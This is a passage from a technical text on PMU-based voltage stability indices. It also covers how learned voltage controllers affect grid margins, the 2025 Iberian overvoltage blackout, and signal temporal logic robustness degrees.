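The bus with the largest *L*<sub>j</sub> is the weakest. The index is 0 without load and approaches 1 at collapse. In the two-bus example, the no-load voltage is *E*, and at a load of 0.8 the index is 0.5, the same as the impedance ratio. The two are equal for any load on a single line, because 1 − *E*/*V* is −*Z*<sub>th</sub>/*Z*<sub>L</sub>. In a larger grid, the L-index requires the impedances of all the lines and phasors from all the buses involved, and relies on the generators holding their voltages.

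Line indices need less. With a PMU at each end of a line and the line's impedance, a computer can apply the two-bus equations to that line alone. One group of indices checks whether the voltage equation has a solution. In the two-bus derivation, the expression under the root had to stay positive, which means that

$$\frac{4X(E^2Q + XP^2)}{E^4} \le 1 .$$

At *P* = 0.8 the left side is 0.64. A second group divides the present power by the line's maximum. The power-based voltage collapse proximity indicator (VCPI) does this with

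$$P_{\max} = \frac{E^2\cos\varphi}{4|Z|\cos^2\!\big((\theta-\varphi)/2\big)},$$

and it gives 0.80 at the same load, the only one of these indices that is a true percentage here. Doig Cardet, in *Analysis on Voltage Stability Indices*, ran several line indices and one based on the Jacobian on a real-time simulator, with a 5-bus and a 39-bus system. VCPI came out best on accuracy, robustness to uncertainty and usefulness for control.

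Some simplifications make a line index insensitive to a particular kind of load. The line collapse proximity index (LCPI) solves the voltage equation with the angle δ between the two ends taken as given. For a line with reactance only, it reduces to 4*XQ*/(*E* cos δ)². The index is then zero for any load that draws no reactive power, even at the tip of the curve, because the formula ignores how δ grows with active power. Real lines have some resistance, which adds a small term for active power, but an operator should still be wary of such an index where most loads draw little reactive power.

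A line index also measures the limit of one line, which may not be the limit of the path that feeds the load. Suppose the two-bus line has a substation halfway along it, with a PMU there and another at the load. When the load reaches the whole line's maximum of 1.0, the voltage at the substation has dropped to 0.79. The second half of the line, treated as a separate two-bus system with that sending voltage, could carry 1.25, so its VCPI is only 0.80 when the whole path is at its limit.

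Two other indices use a geometric view of the same equations. When the real part of the load voltage is plotted against the imaginary part, the reactive power equation is a circle and, for a line without resistance, the active power equation is a straight line. The operating point lies where they cross. In the example, the circle has a radius of 0.5, and the straight line is 0.4 from the circle's centre at *P* = 0.8 and touches the circle at *P* = 1.0. With resistance, both curves are circles. *PMU-based Distributed Non-iterative Algorithm for Real-time Voltage Stability Monitoring* (2019) uses this geometry to define an index that falls to zero at the critical bus, calculated from PMU data that neighbouring buses exchange. Guddanti, Matavalam and Weng (2022), in *Local Measurement Based Robust Voltage Stability Index & Identification of Voltage Collapse*, derive a local version, which they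 present as a way to avoid the noise sensitivity of Thévenin estimation.

### Sensitivities and the tap-changer test

Sensitivity indices skip the source model and look directly at how the load bus responds to small changes. Apparent power, the combination of active and reactive power, is *S* = *VI*\* in phasor form. When the current changes a little, *S* changes by about Δ*V* *I*\* + *V*Δ*I*\*. At the limit the two parts cancel. Dividing by *V*Δ*I*\* gives the S-difference criterion,

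$$\mathrm{SDC} = \left|1+\frac{\Delta V\,I^*}{V\,\Delta I^*}\right|,$$

which falls from 1 to 0. In the earlier example, the load change raised the current by 4.1% and lowered the voltage by 1.1%, so delivered power still rose by about 3%.

Sensitivity indices detect the limit well but measure the distance to it poorly. Hagmar and colleagues describe them as highly nonlinear close to collapse and very sensitive to noise. For example, some indices use the slope of the two-bus power-voltage curve, whose magnitude is 0.37 at 80% of maximum load, 0.94 at 95%, 2.3 at 99% and infinite at the maximum. Most of the warning comes too late for preventive action. Hagmar and colleagues therefore assign these indices mainly to emergency uses, such as disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the grid.

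Tap-changing transformers can reveal voltage instability during normal operation. Each transformer feeds a local network and adjusts its turns ratio *r* in steps to hold the voltage on the customers' side. Lowering *r* normally raises that voltage, but it also makes the load draw more current from the transmission grid, which lowers the voltage on the grid side. Past the limit, this drop outweighs the effect of the lower ratio, and the customers' voltage falls. The method known as local identification of voltage emergency situations (LIVES) checks whether a tap change meant to raise the voltage leaves it lower, which means the operating point is unstable.

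For the two-bus line with a load impedance *Z* behind the transformer, the customers' voltage is

$$V_2 = \frac{E\,rZ}{\sqrt{r^4Z^2+X^2}},$$

and it is highest when *r*²*Z* = *X*, where the load impedance seen from the grid equals the source impedance. With *Z* = 1.0, lowering *r* by 1% raises the customers' voltage from 0.894 to 0.900. With *Z* = 0.4, the same step lowers it from 0.625 to 0.623. In practice other transformers change taps at about the same time, so LIVES judges the net effect over a cycle of tap operations. This lets it account for slow load recovery that other local indices miss.

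The New LIVES Index (NLI) applies the same principle with a PMU on the transmission side. It divides the change in imported power by the change in apparent conductance *G* = Re(*I*/*V*), a measure of the load's demand. The ratio is positive while extra demand still increases the imported power, and becomes negative once extra demand reduces it.

The table applies these indices to the two-bus line, with no reactive load and an exact measurement each time.

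| Index | Value at the limit | 50% of maximum load | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impedance ratio and L-index | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Existence of a solution | 1 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| VCPI (power) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| LCPI | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SDC | 0 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0 |
| NLI (here in per unit) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0 |

All the indices except LCPI give the same limit, but their values differ before it is reached, so a threshold tuned for one index is meaningless for another.

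### Generator limits

The table assumes the source never runs out of reactive power. With the limit of 0.5 per unit from the earlier example, the operating point becomes unstable at a load of 0.866. The impedance ratio just below that load is 0.58, so an alarm set at 0.7 would not sound before the collapse.

While a generator has reactive power to spare, it holds its terminal voltage, and the Thévenin source effectively begins at its terminals. Once the generator reaches its limit, the fixed voltage moves back behind its internal reactance, and the source impedance jumps. *Voltage Stability Monitoring using a Modified Thevenin Impedance* (2017) points out that the impedance depends on the operating state of the generators and so differs from the short-circuit impedance that engineers might otherwise look up. An estimate fitted only to measurements from before the jump cannot predict it.

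Rizvi and colleagues show the effect on a standard 9-bus system. They raised the load until the power flow calculation failed, and the impedance ratio at one bus went abruptly from 0.7 to more than 0.9 as the second generator ran out of reactive power. Their remedy is to predict which generators will run out next. The program fits each generator's remaining reserve as a quadratic function of the total reactive load, finds where it reaches zero, and recomputes the impedance ratio as if the nearest generators were already at their limits. The final index is a weighted average,

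$$\mathrm{WVSI} = w\,k_{\text{now}} + (1-w)\,k_{\text{limited}},$$

where *w* is the fraction of those generators' reactive capacity that is still available. The index thus shifts smoothly towards the worse case as the reserve shrinks.

To test the index, Rizvi and colleagues simulated 528 contingencies on systems with 14, 57 and 118 buses and used continuation power flow to decide which were critical. The index correctly identified 65 of the 69 critical cases and raised 13 false alarms among the other 459. The four misses matter more to an operator than the false alarms. Rizvi and colleagues set the thresholds through simulation experiments, at 0.75 for the two smaller systems and 0.85 for the largest, so a utility would have to tune the threshold on its own grid and check it as the network changes.

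Line outages cause a similar difficulty, because an index based on past measurements describes the grid as it was when they were taken, not how it would perform without one of its lines. *Online Voltage Stability Monitoring and Coordinated Secondary Voltage Control*, a doctoral thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), uses a dynamic model of the Norwegian grid to compare a Thévenin estimate based only on measurements with one based on network topology. The two methods gave comparable impedances and both detected the margin to instability, but only the topology-based method could estimate the impedance that would follow an outage.

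### Comparisons and field experience

Hagmar and colleagues sort the local indices by how they work and match each group to a task. They suggest using Thévenin indices in fairly calm conditions to track the margin at a bus between slower full assessments. They rate line indices as more robust, partly because these need no estimation window, and consider most of them suitable for both prevention and emergencies. LIVES suits emergency action and local protection. They also cite studies in which Thévenin methods performed poorly on meshed networks, where power reaches a load by several routes. Other loads on those routes vary at the same time, which changes the equivalent source at each bus.

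*Comparison of Voltage Stability Indices Based on Synchronized PMU Measurements*, by Valéria Monteiro de Souza, Rodrigues de Brito and Uhlen (2023), tests three local methods in dynamic simulations of a 3-bus and a 9-bus system. The researchers varied the type of load, disconnected lines, moved the PMUs and added noise, and judged each method by how accurately it found the point of maximum power. Each method had strengths and weaknesses that depended on the conditions. NTNU's *Valéria Monteiro de Souza* page lists two later papers by the same three researchers, a further comparison from 2024 and a 2026 paper on identifying and preventing voltage instability in real time. De Souza's research is part of an early-warning project of the Norwegian and Swedish grid operators, Statnett and Svenska kraftnät.

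Operators have been slow to adopt these indices. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative's roadmap, which *Voltage Stability Monitoring Detection Control* reproduces, rated wide-area voltage stability monitoring as easy to deploy, within one to three years. In 2018, Hagmar and colleagues still found very little practical experience with local indices, which they attributed mainly to doubts about robustness. Because blackouts are so costly, they wrote, operators value a reliable index over a fast one, and the lack of experience also discourages them.

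More recently, in *A Comprehensive Toolbox for Voltage Stability Assessment of the Swiss Transmission System*, Papadopoulos, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) tested NLI and a single-line version, the relay-based local index (RLI), on a dynamic model of the Swiss grid. They raised demand around Zurich by 1% every 5 seconds until the voltage collapsed. Both indices crossed zero while the voltage was still above 0.95 per unit, a level that would not have worried an operator.

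Papadopoulos and colleagues then computed RLI from 72 hours of real PMU data on a 380 kV line between Switzerland and France. The index stayed stable during normal operation, which is encouraging evidence that it avoids false alarms. The data included no voltage collapse, so this test could not determine whether the index would detect one.

The Swiss test also shows the window dilemma in practice. The program compares values 7 seconds apart and, for the French line, keeps only samples in which conductance changed by more than about 5%. Steady load growth at the rate in the Zurich simulation changes conductance by roughly 1.5% in 7 seconds until the voltage begins to fall quickly. Each line has its own threshold, so the Zurich result may have used a lower one. But a filter strict enough to suppress noise on the French line could prevent the index from being calculated during slow growth, when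 an operator would have the most time to act.

Some collapses are too fast for a 7-second comparison. After a fault, the small motors in air conditioners can stall and draw heavy current, which holds the voltage down for several seconds. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, such motors played a key role in the Balkan blackout of June 2024. They assess this risk separately by simulating faults. In their Swiss cases, the voltage recovered in time because air conditioning is only a modest share of the load.

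ENTSO-E identifies several problems in the measurement chain. Some PMUs still send data in a 16-bit integer format, which rounds frequency in steps as large as the small oscillations that operators want to see, and ENTSO-E advises switching to a 32-bit format. Most devices take their time from GPS, which also has limitations. Instability driven by power electronics can develop within milliseconds, too fast for PMUs to follow, so ENTSO-E suggests using devices that record the full waveform to capture it.

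Vendors also use different and often proprietary methods to assess instability, and ENTSO-E warns that their outputs are generally not comparable. Two neighbouring operators could each see a stability index of 0.6 and be at very different distances from voltage collapse. ENTSO-E calls for standard outputs and agreed criteria on where to place PMUs.

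## Grid margins when a learned controller regulates voltage

The indices calculated from phasor measurements require voltages, currents and sometimes a network model, but not the voltage controller's code or weights. An operator can therefore compute them for both engineer-written and learned controllers, and can keep computing them after retraining. But a distance to collapse concerns loads higher than the present one, and the voltage at those loads depends on how the controller responds. Every index includes some assumption about that response, usually unstated.

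### A perfect voltage with little room left

Take the two-bus line again, with *E* = 1, *X* = 0.5 and a load that draws no reactive power. Now add a device at the load bus that can inject reactive power, and a controller that adjusts the injection *Q*<sub>c</sub> to hold the load voltage at 1.0. The power equations become *P* = 2 sin δ and *Q*<sub>c</sub> = 2(1 − cos δ), so the controller must inject

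$$Q_c = 2 - \sqrt{4 - P^2}.$$

That is 0.17 per unit at a load of 0.8, 0.27 at 1.0 and 0.40 at 1.2. The equations depend on the controller only through its injection, so they hold for both a trained network and a hand-written rule.

Suppose the device can inject at most *Q̄*. Beyond that point the injection stays constant and the voltage begins to fall along an ordinary nose curve. The tip is where the expression under the root in the two-bus solution reaches zero, which gives a maximum load of

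$$P_{\max} = \frac{E^2}{2X}\sqrt{1 + \frac{4X\bar Q}{E^2}} .$$

With a ceiling of 0.40, the maximum load is √1.8, or 1.34. At a load of 1.2 the voltage is still exactly 1.0, but the loading margin is only 0.14.

| Load *P* | Voltage | Injection | Unused capacity | Loading margin | Impedance ratio | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
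| 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 1.00, then 0.45 |
| 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Between loads of 0.8 and 1.2 the margin shrinks by three quarters while the voltage stays the same, so no formula based on voltage magnitude alone could detect the change. Knowing the injection as well is not enough. Two substations could each serve a load of 1.0 at a voltage of 1.00 with an injection of 0.27, but if one device can inject at most 0.40 and the other 0.30, their margins are 0.34 and 0.26. An operator also needs to know the unused capacity. Once that capacity reaches zero it stops changing, and the falling voltage becomes the useful reading.

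A larger device removes even that late warning. With a ceiling of 1.2, the controller holds the voltage at 1.00 up to a load of 1.83, where the device reaches its ceiling. The operating point is then already on the lower, unstable part of the new curve, so the voltage stays at 1.00 until the collapse starts. Generators can cause the same limit-induced collapse.

The ceiling can vary because an inverter's limited current must supply both active and reactive power. An inverter rated at 0.5 has 0.4 left for reactive power when it delivers 0.3 of active power, but only 0.3 when stronger sunshine raises its active power to 0.4. For the two-bus line, this lowers the maximum net load from 1.34 to 1.26.

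The margin also depends on how the device behaves at its limit. The maximum load of 1.34 assumes that the device keeps supplying 0.40 of reactive power as the voltage falls. If it can only hold its current constant, as an inverter at its current limit does, its reactive power falls in proportion to the voltage and the maximum load is 1.29. If it acts like a fixed capacitor, its reactive power falls with the square of the voltage and the maximum load is 1.25. At a load of 1.2, the margin is therefore 0.14, 0.09 or 0.05, although all three devices look identical up to that load.

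### What the indices assume about the controller

At a load of 0.8, the margin depends heavily on what we assume about the controller. If the injection stays at its current 0.17, the margin is 0.35. If the controller holds the voltage until its injection reaches 0.40, the margin is 0.54. A controller with unlimited capacity could hold the voltage up to a load of 2.0, for a margin of 1.20. The learned policy can also set a lower limit than the hardware does. If a network has learned never to command more than 0.30, the load limit is 1.26, although the device could support 1.34.

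Converting the impedance ratio to a percentage of maximum load assumes that the ratio of reactive to active power is constant, and therefore that the injection will keep growing in proportion to the load. The resulting estimate of maximum load is too low before the device reaches its injection limit and too high once it does. At a load of 0.8, the estimate is 1.23, which is too low because the controller will increase its injection faster than the load grows. At a load of 1.2, the estimate is 1.39, which is too high because the device cannot inject any more.

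To compute the L-index, an engineer sorts buses into load buses and generator buses. Classing the controlled bus as a generator bus assumes that its voltage will hold. On the two-bus line, this would leave no load bus, so there would be no L-index to compute.

NLI, which compares changes in power with changes in conductance, is the most misleading here. At a constant voltage of 1.0, power and conductance are equal, so the index stays at 1.00 until the device reaches its limit, then drops immediately to 0.45. It correctly describes the response to a small increase in load but doesn't indicate how long the controller can sustain that response.

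### Controller action inside the estimation window

Thévenin methods assume a constant source. A controller on the source side of the PMU violates this assumption, but one on the load side does not, because the estimate treats the load and the controller as one unit. The violation occurs in the two-bus line if the PMU measures only the current that goes to customers, because the injecting device is then on the source side.

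Suppose the load's conductance rises by 5% from a starting load of 1.0. At first the injected current stays the same and the voltage dips to 0.990. The controller then restores the voltage to 1.0. The estimated source impedance, −Δ*V*/Δ*I*, depends on which two moments the monitor compares.

| Samples compared | Estimated impedance | Impedance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before the load change, and during the dip | 0.50j | 0.53 |
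| During the dip, and after the controller acts | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| Before the load change, and after the controller acts | −0.26 + 0.43j | 0.53 |

The line's actual impedance is 0.5j. Samples taken before the controller acts give exactly this value. Samples that capture only the controller's action give a ratio of 1.00, which falsely indicates collapse, as any change in the source alone would. When the window includes both sets of samples, the estimated impedance has the right magnitude but a negative resistance.

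For small load changes under perfect voltage control, the estimate is *jXe*<sup>jδ</sup>, and the impedance ratio is *XP*. This ratio reaches 1 at a load of 2.0, the maximum with unlimited control. At a load of 1.2 it is only 0.60, although the line is at 89% of its real maximum. A fast controller therefore adds noise to the estimate and also makes the grid look as if control were unlimited.

A shorter window helps only if the PMU can report several times before the controller responds. The Swiss test of NLI compared values 7 seconds apart, and many inverter controls would finish acting in that time. Measuring the injected current and subtracting it from the load current works better, and restores 0.5j in all three cases. This requires a sensor on the device but no access to the policy. But in a large grid, many other controllers remain on the source side, and an operator would need to measure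 or model their actions too.

### What inverters change

*Stability Analysis in IBR-Dominated Grids* (Cecati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews grids dominated by inverter-based resources (IBRs), such as solar plants and batteries. It identifies current limits as one of the main causes of static instability, in which no steady operating point exists. A synchronous generator can exceed its rated current for a while, but an inverter must limit its current quickly to protect its semiconductors. After a fault, the operating point that would exist without the limit may no longer be available.

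Cecati and colleagues also warn that improving one kind of stability can harm another. Slow synchronisation with the grid helps an inverter avoid growing oscillations after small disturbances, but makes it more likely to lose synchronism after large ones. A Thévenin equivalent leaves out the grid's inertial response, which affects frequency oscillations. It can still describe a steady-state loading limit, but the margin to that limit does not measure the risk of oscillations or loss of synchronism.

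Control settings can move the loading limit. In *Voltage Stability of Inverter-Based Systems*, Chatterjee and Geng (2025) analysed a single inverter connected through a line to a strong grid. They studied a grid-following inverter, which synchronises to an existing voltage and delivers set amounts of power, and a grid-forming inverter, which helps to establish the voltage, both common designs. The margin to a saddle-node bifurcation depended most on the reactive power setpoint and a current-controller gain in the grid-following design, and on a voltage-controller gain in the grid-forming design. Fast electrical changes in the line did not affect the margin, so engineers can leave them out of this calculation.

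If a new control policy changes an inverter's control settings, the loading margin can change even if the lines and the load stay the same. Calculating the new margin requires a model of the inverter's controls, which manufacturers often keep confidential. Cecati and colleagues say this secrecy is one reason for the growing interest in models fitted to data, but that such models generalise poorly to operating conditions or inverter configurations missing from the data.

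### A learned controller that is stable by construction

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, designed neural networks that set the reactive power of solar inverters and provably keep a simplified grid model stable. At each step, the network reads the voltages *v* and computes a target φ(*v*). The inverters then move a fraction ε of the way from their present reactive output *q* towards the target:

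$$q(t+1) = q(t) + \varepsilon\big(\varphi(v(t)) - q(t)\big).$$

The proof has two conditions. Taken across all the inverters, higher voltages must not lead to higher injections, and the steps must be small enough:

$$\big(\varphi(v)-\varphi(v')\big)^{\top}(v-v') \le 0, \qquad \varepsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1+L^2\lVert X\rVert^2}\right\}.$$

Here *L* is the steepest slope of the network's response, and the matrix *X* describes how much reactive injections raise the voltages. Yuan and colleagues meet the first condition by training a network whose output is a convex function of the voltages, one that curves only upwards, and using the negative of its gradient as the target. The condition then holds whatever weights the training produces. Retraining can still change *L*, so an engineer would have to check the step size again.

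The proof uses a linear approximation with constant *X*, but on a real line the effect of reactive power on voltage grows as the load approaches its limit. On the two-bus line with the voltage held at 1.0, voltage rises with reactive power at a rate of 0.50 with no load, 0.67 at a load of 1.2 and 4.9 at a load of 1.7, if the device is large enough to operate there. For a controller with a slope of 10, the formula allows any ε below 0.077. At a load of 1.7, however, the steps remain stable only for ε below 0.04, so a setting of 0.07 would satisfy the formula and still cause the voltage to overshoot further at each step.

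Yuan and colleagues note that even if the linear model is stable everywhere, the nonlinear model is guaranteed to be stable only near its operating point, and they leave the size of that safe neighbourhood for future work. Their tests clip commands at each inverter's reactive limit, but their theoretical analysis omits this clipping. On the two-bus line, the inverter eventually reaches that limit and can no longer control the voltage.

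Yuan and colleagues simulated a 49-bus model of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, with controllers on 13 solar generators. They trained the networks on 22 days of load and solar data from February 2020, scaled to produce large voltage deviations, and tested them on data from 29 February with added noise. The objective to be minimised combined squared voltage deviations with power losses from reactive injections. Networks that used only their own bus's voltage reduced the day's objective value by 67.5% compared with no control, and networks that shared all 13 measurements reduced it by 70.6%. An optimiser with information from the whole grid reduced it by 80.8%. A 1% error in the voltage measurements raised the objective value for the local controllers by less than half a percent.

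These results are good evidence of accurate voltage regulation, although only in simulation. The cost does not directly reward keeping reactive capacity in reserve. On the two-bus line, a controller could do very well on the voltage part of the cost at a load of 1.2, even though the device has no reactive capacity left at that load, so an operator would still need a separate measure of reserve.

### Agents rewarded for damping

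Training can include stability in the reward. In Papadopoulos, Tsaousoglou and Vorwerk (2026), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation*, an agent switches lines, changes generator outputs and adjusts generator voltages on a simulated 9-bus grid. The reward penalises overloaded lines, including those that would become overloaded after any single line outage, and adds a term for the damping ratio

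$$\zeta = \frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}} .$$

An oscillation decays or grows at a rate given by σ and has frequency ω. Its damping ratio is positive if it decays and negative if it grows. The agent's reward is based on the least damped oscillation in the system.

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained five versions of this agent and tested them on 500 unseen load trajectories, each 20 steps long. Across the 50,000 steps, the power flow always converged and no damping ratio was negative. On the trajectory with the highest final damping, the agent reached a damping ratio of 15.37%, while a policy that acts only when lines are overloaded reached 7.78%. In another comparison of 20 trajectories, the agent's operating points always had the longer critical clearing time, which is the longest a short circuit can last before generators lose synchronism.

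The damping ratio measures the margin between the present operating point and growing oscillations, but not how much more load the grid can supply. The reward includes a penalty of 10,000 when the power flow fails to converge, so the agent learns to avoid such states, but the penalty gives no graded warning as the grid approaches its loading limit. The simulated loads are constant admittances, which draw less power as voltage falls. On the two-bus line, such a load always has an operating point, so success with this model is weak evidence of how the agent would handle voltage collapse.

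Generator voltages had to stay between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, but the reward did not depend on whether they were in the middle of that range or at its edge. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the Iberian blackout, where measures against oscillations had also raised voltages, as evidence that a response to one problem can make another worse.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, high voltage caused the Spanish and Portuguese grids to collapse, the first European blackout of that kind according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Fixed control rules, manual switching and protective relays all contributed. At 12:32:57, overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces within the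 next two seconds. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

Each loss of generation removed reactive power absorption and reduced the power on some transmission lines. A high-voltage line produces reactive power through its capacitance and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current, so a lightly loaded line has a surplus that pushes voltage up. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect.

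The expert panel found no single root cause of the blackout, and analysts emphasize different factors. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) names overlooked interactions between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause, whereas POWER's account of the panel's report treats the oscillations as a precondition. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez) focuses on renewable plants with fixed power factors and points to voltage instability during the preceding week. All three accounts give rising voltage a central role, so an operator needed to know how close the grid was to the voltage at which equipment would disconnect.

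Regulations made that distance small. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while the upper limit in Portugal was 420 kV. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. With the grid at its highest permitted voltage, there could therefore be 5 kV or no margin left before generators were free to disconnect. The expert panel recommends that Spain apply the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe, which would leave 15 to 20 kV.

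An index of distance to low-voltage collapse would not measure this gap. A small calculation on the two-bus line, with 400 kV as 1.0 per unit, shows why. The load is only 0.2, and nearby plants initially absorb all the surplus reactive power at the load bus. Some of that absorption is then lost.

| Lost absorption | Voltage | Room below 435 kV | Loading margin | Impedance ratio | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
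| 0 | 398 kV | 37 kV | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 417 kV | 18 kV | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 435 kV | 0 kV | 0.98 | 0.12 | 1.17 |

The loading margin and NLI both improve as the voltage rises to the disconnection level, because surplus reactive power lets a line deliver more load. The impedance ratio barely changes and remains far from 1. These indices correctly measure the distance to a point where the power flow equations have no solution, and at 435 kV a solution still exists. The danger is disconnection by relays, whose settings do not appear in those equations.

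Low and high voltage also need different remedies. Disconnecting customers can save a grid from low-voltage collapse, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. In Spain and Portugal, falling frequency triggered automatic load shedding, but the shedding could not stop the blackout.

A direct measure of the remaining room would subtract the voltage at each plant from that plant's actual disconnection setting. It would also need to include how much more reactive power the grid could absorb, and how quickly. At 12:32, operators had connected about 58% of the reactive capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some reactors during the low-voltage phases of the oscillations and had to reconnect them by hand. Very little of the remaining capacity was available in the minute before the first large disconnection.

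According to POWER, the panel's simulations showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors and a real-time display of reactive margins. For high voltage, the display has to show the capacity to absorb reactive power, because the capacity to inject it, which set the limit in the earlier two-bus example, does not protect against high voltage.

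Even with such a display, the disconnection level would be uncertain. Some plants had relays set below the required voltage, and some of those relays acted without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and grid operators mostly could not see them. PMU data cannot fully resolve these events afterwards. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports 435.4 kV at the time of one disconnection, but the panel warned that the loss of generation might already have affected that reading because of the way PMUs calculate and time-stamp phasors. With a gap of 5 kV or less, a voltage error of even 1%, about 4 kV, could hide most of the remaining margin.

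Three weeks later, on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia also had a blackout after its grid operated above the 420 kV limit. ENTSO-E (2026) reported that the overvoltage disconnected every transformer between the country's 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

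## Signal temporal logic: how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule

Many operating limits include a duration or a deadline. A protective relay may disconnect a plant if a voltage peak lasts, but not if the peak is brief. A grid operator may accept a deep voltage dip after a fault if the voltage recovers within two seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such rules, and the robustness degree measures by how much a recorded trajectory satisfies or breaks one.

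### Two rules in words and symbols

For the braking car, a rule might require that the gap *d* to the obstacle always stays at least 5 m over the next six seconds. For a grid, a rule might cover ten seconds and require that whenever the voltage *V* falls below 0.90 per unit, it returns to at least 0.95 within two seconds. In STL the two rules are

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,6]}\,(d \ge 5), \qquad \mathbf{G}_{[0,10]}\big(V < 0.90 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(V \ge 0.95)\big).$$

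**G** ("globally") means always, **F** ("finally") means eventually, and the arrow means "if … then". Some authors write □ and ◇ instead of **G** and **F**. The numbers in brackets are the start and end of a time window, in seconds from the moment under consideration.

The basic parts of a rule are predicates, which are comparisons such as *d* ≥ 5. "Not", "and" and "until" build longer rules from them, and all the other operators can be defined using these three. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B". "Eventually A" is "true until A", and "always A" is "not eventually not A".

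A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a trajectory that barely satisfies a rule from one that satisfies it easily. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) compares two responses of a simple feedback controller that must keep a signal at or below 1.1. The first response satisfies the rule with a robustness degree of 0.048, the distance between its peak and the limit. The second breaks the rule with a robustness degree of −0.198, because its peak is 0.198 above the limit.

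### Computing the robustness degree

The computer calculates ρ(φ, *t*), the robustness degree of rule φ at time *t*, from the predicates outwards, with one formula for each operator.

| Rule | Meaning at time *t* | Robustness degree at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) ≥ *c* | the measured quantity is at least *c* | *f*(*x*(*t*)) − *c* |
| not φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, *t*) |
| φ and ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
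| φ or ψ | at least one holds | the larger of ρ(φ, *t*) and ρ(ψ, *t*) |
| **G**<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | φ holds throughout the window | the smallest ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b* |
| **F**<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the largest ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ from *t*+*a* to *t*+*b* |

"Until" combines both kinds of search. The rule φ **U** ψ requires ψ to hold at some moment in the window and φ to hold up to that moment:

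$$\rho(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \min_{t''\in[t,\,t']}\rho(\varphi,t'')\Big).$$

For each candidate moment *t*′, the computer compares how well ψ holds at *t*′ with how well φ has held up to *t*′ and takes the smaller value. It then keeps the largest of these values.

Suppose a fault pulls the voltage down to 0.70, and a recorder samples it every half second. The voltage stays at 0.98 after the last row. At each moment, the recovery rule holds if the voltage is at least 0.90 now or reaches 0.95 within two seconds, so the rule's robustness degree is the larger of the robustness degrees of these two conditions.

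| Time (s) | Voltage | Voltage − 0.90 | Highest voltage in the next 2 s − 0.95 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

"Always" takes the smallest value in the last column, so the whole trajectory has a robustness degree of 0.02.

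### What the sign and the size prove

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proved for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, that a trajectory satisfies the rule if this value is positive and breaks it if the value is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive because the trajectory lies exactly on a boundary, and the value is zero whether or not the rule allows the boundary itself.

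If the robustness degree is ε, any trajectory that differs from the recorded one by less than |ε| at every moment gets the same verdict, because minima, maxima and changes of sign never amplify a change. If the signal moves by less than |ε|, each predicate's value does too, and so does the final result, which therefore can't cross zero. In the voltage example, errors of less than 0.02 in every reading could not have reversed the verdict.

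This argument holds only if each predicate's value measures a distance. At a voltage of 0.96, the predicate *V* ≥ 0.95 has a value of 0.01. An engineer could write the same limit as *V*² ≥ 0.9025, which has a value of 0.019, but a voltage drop of just over 0.01 would still break it.

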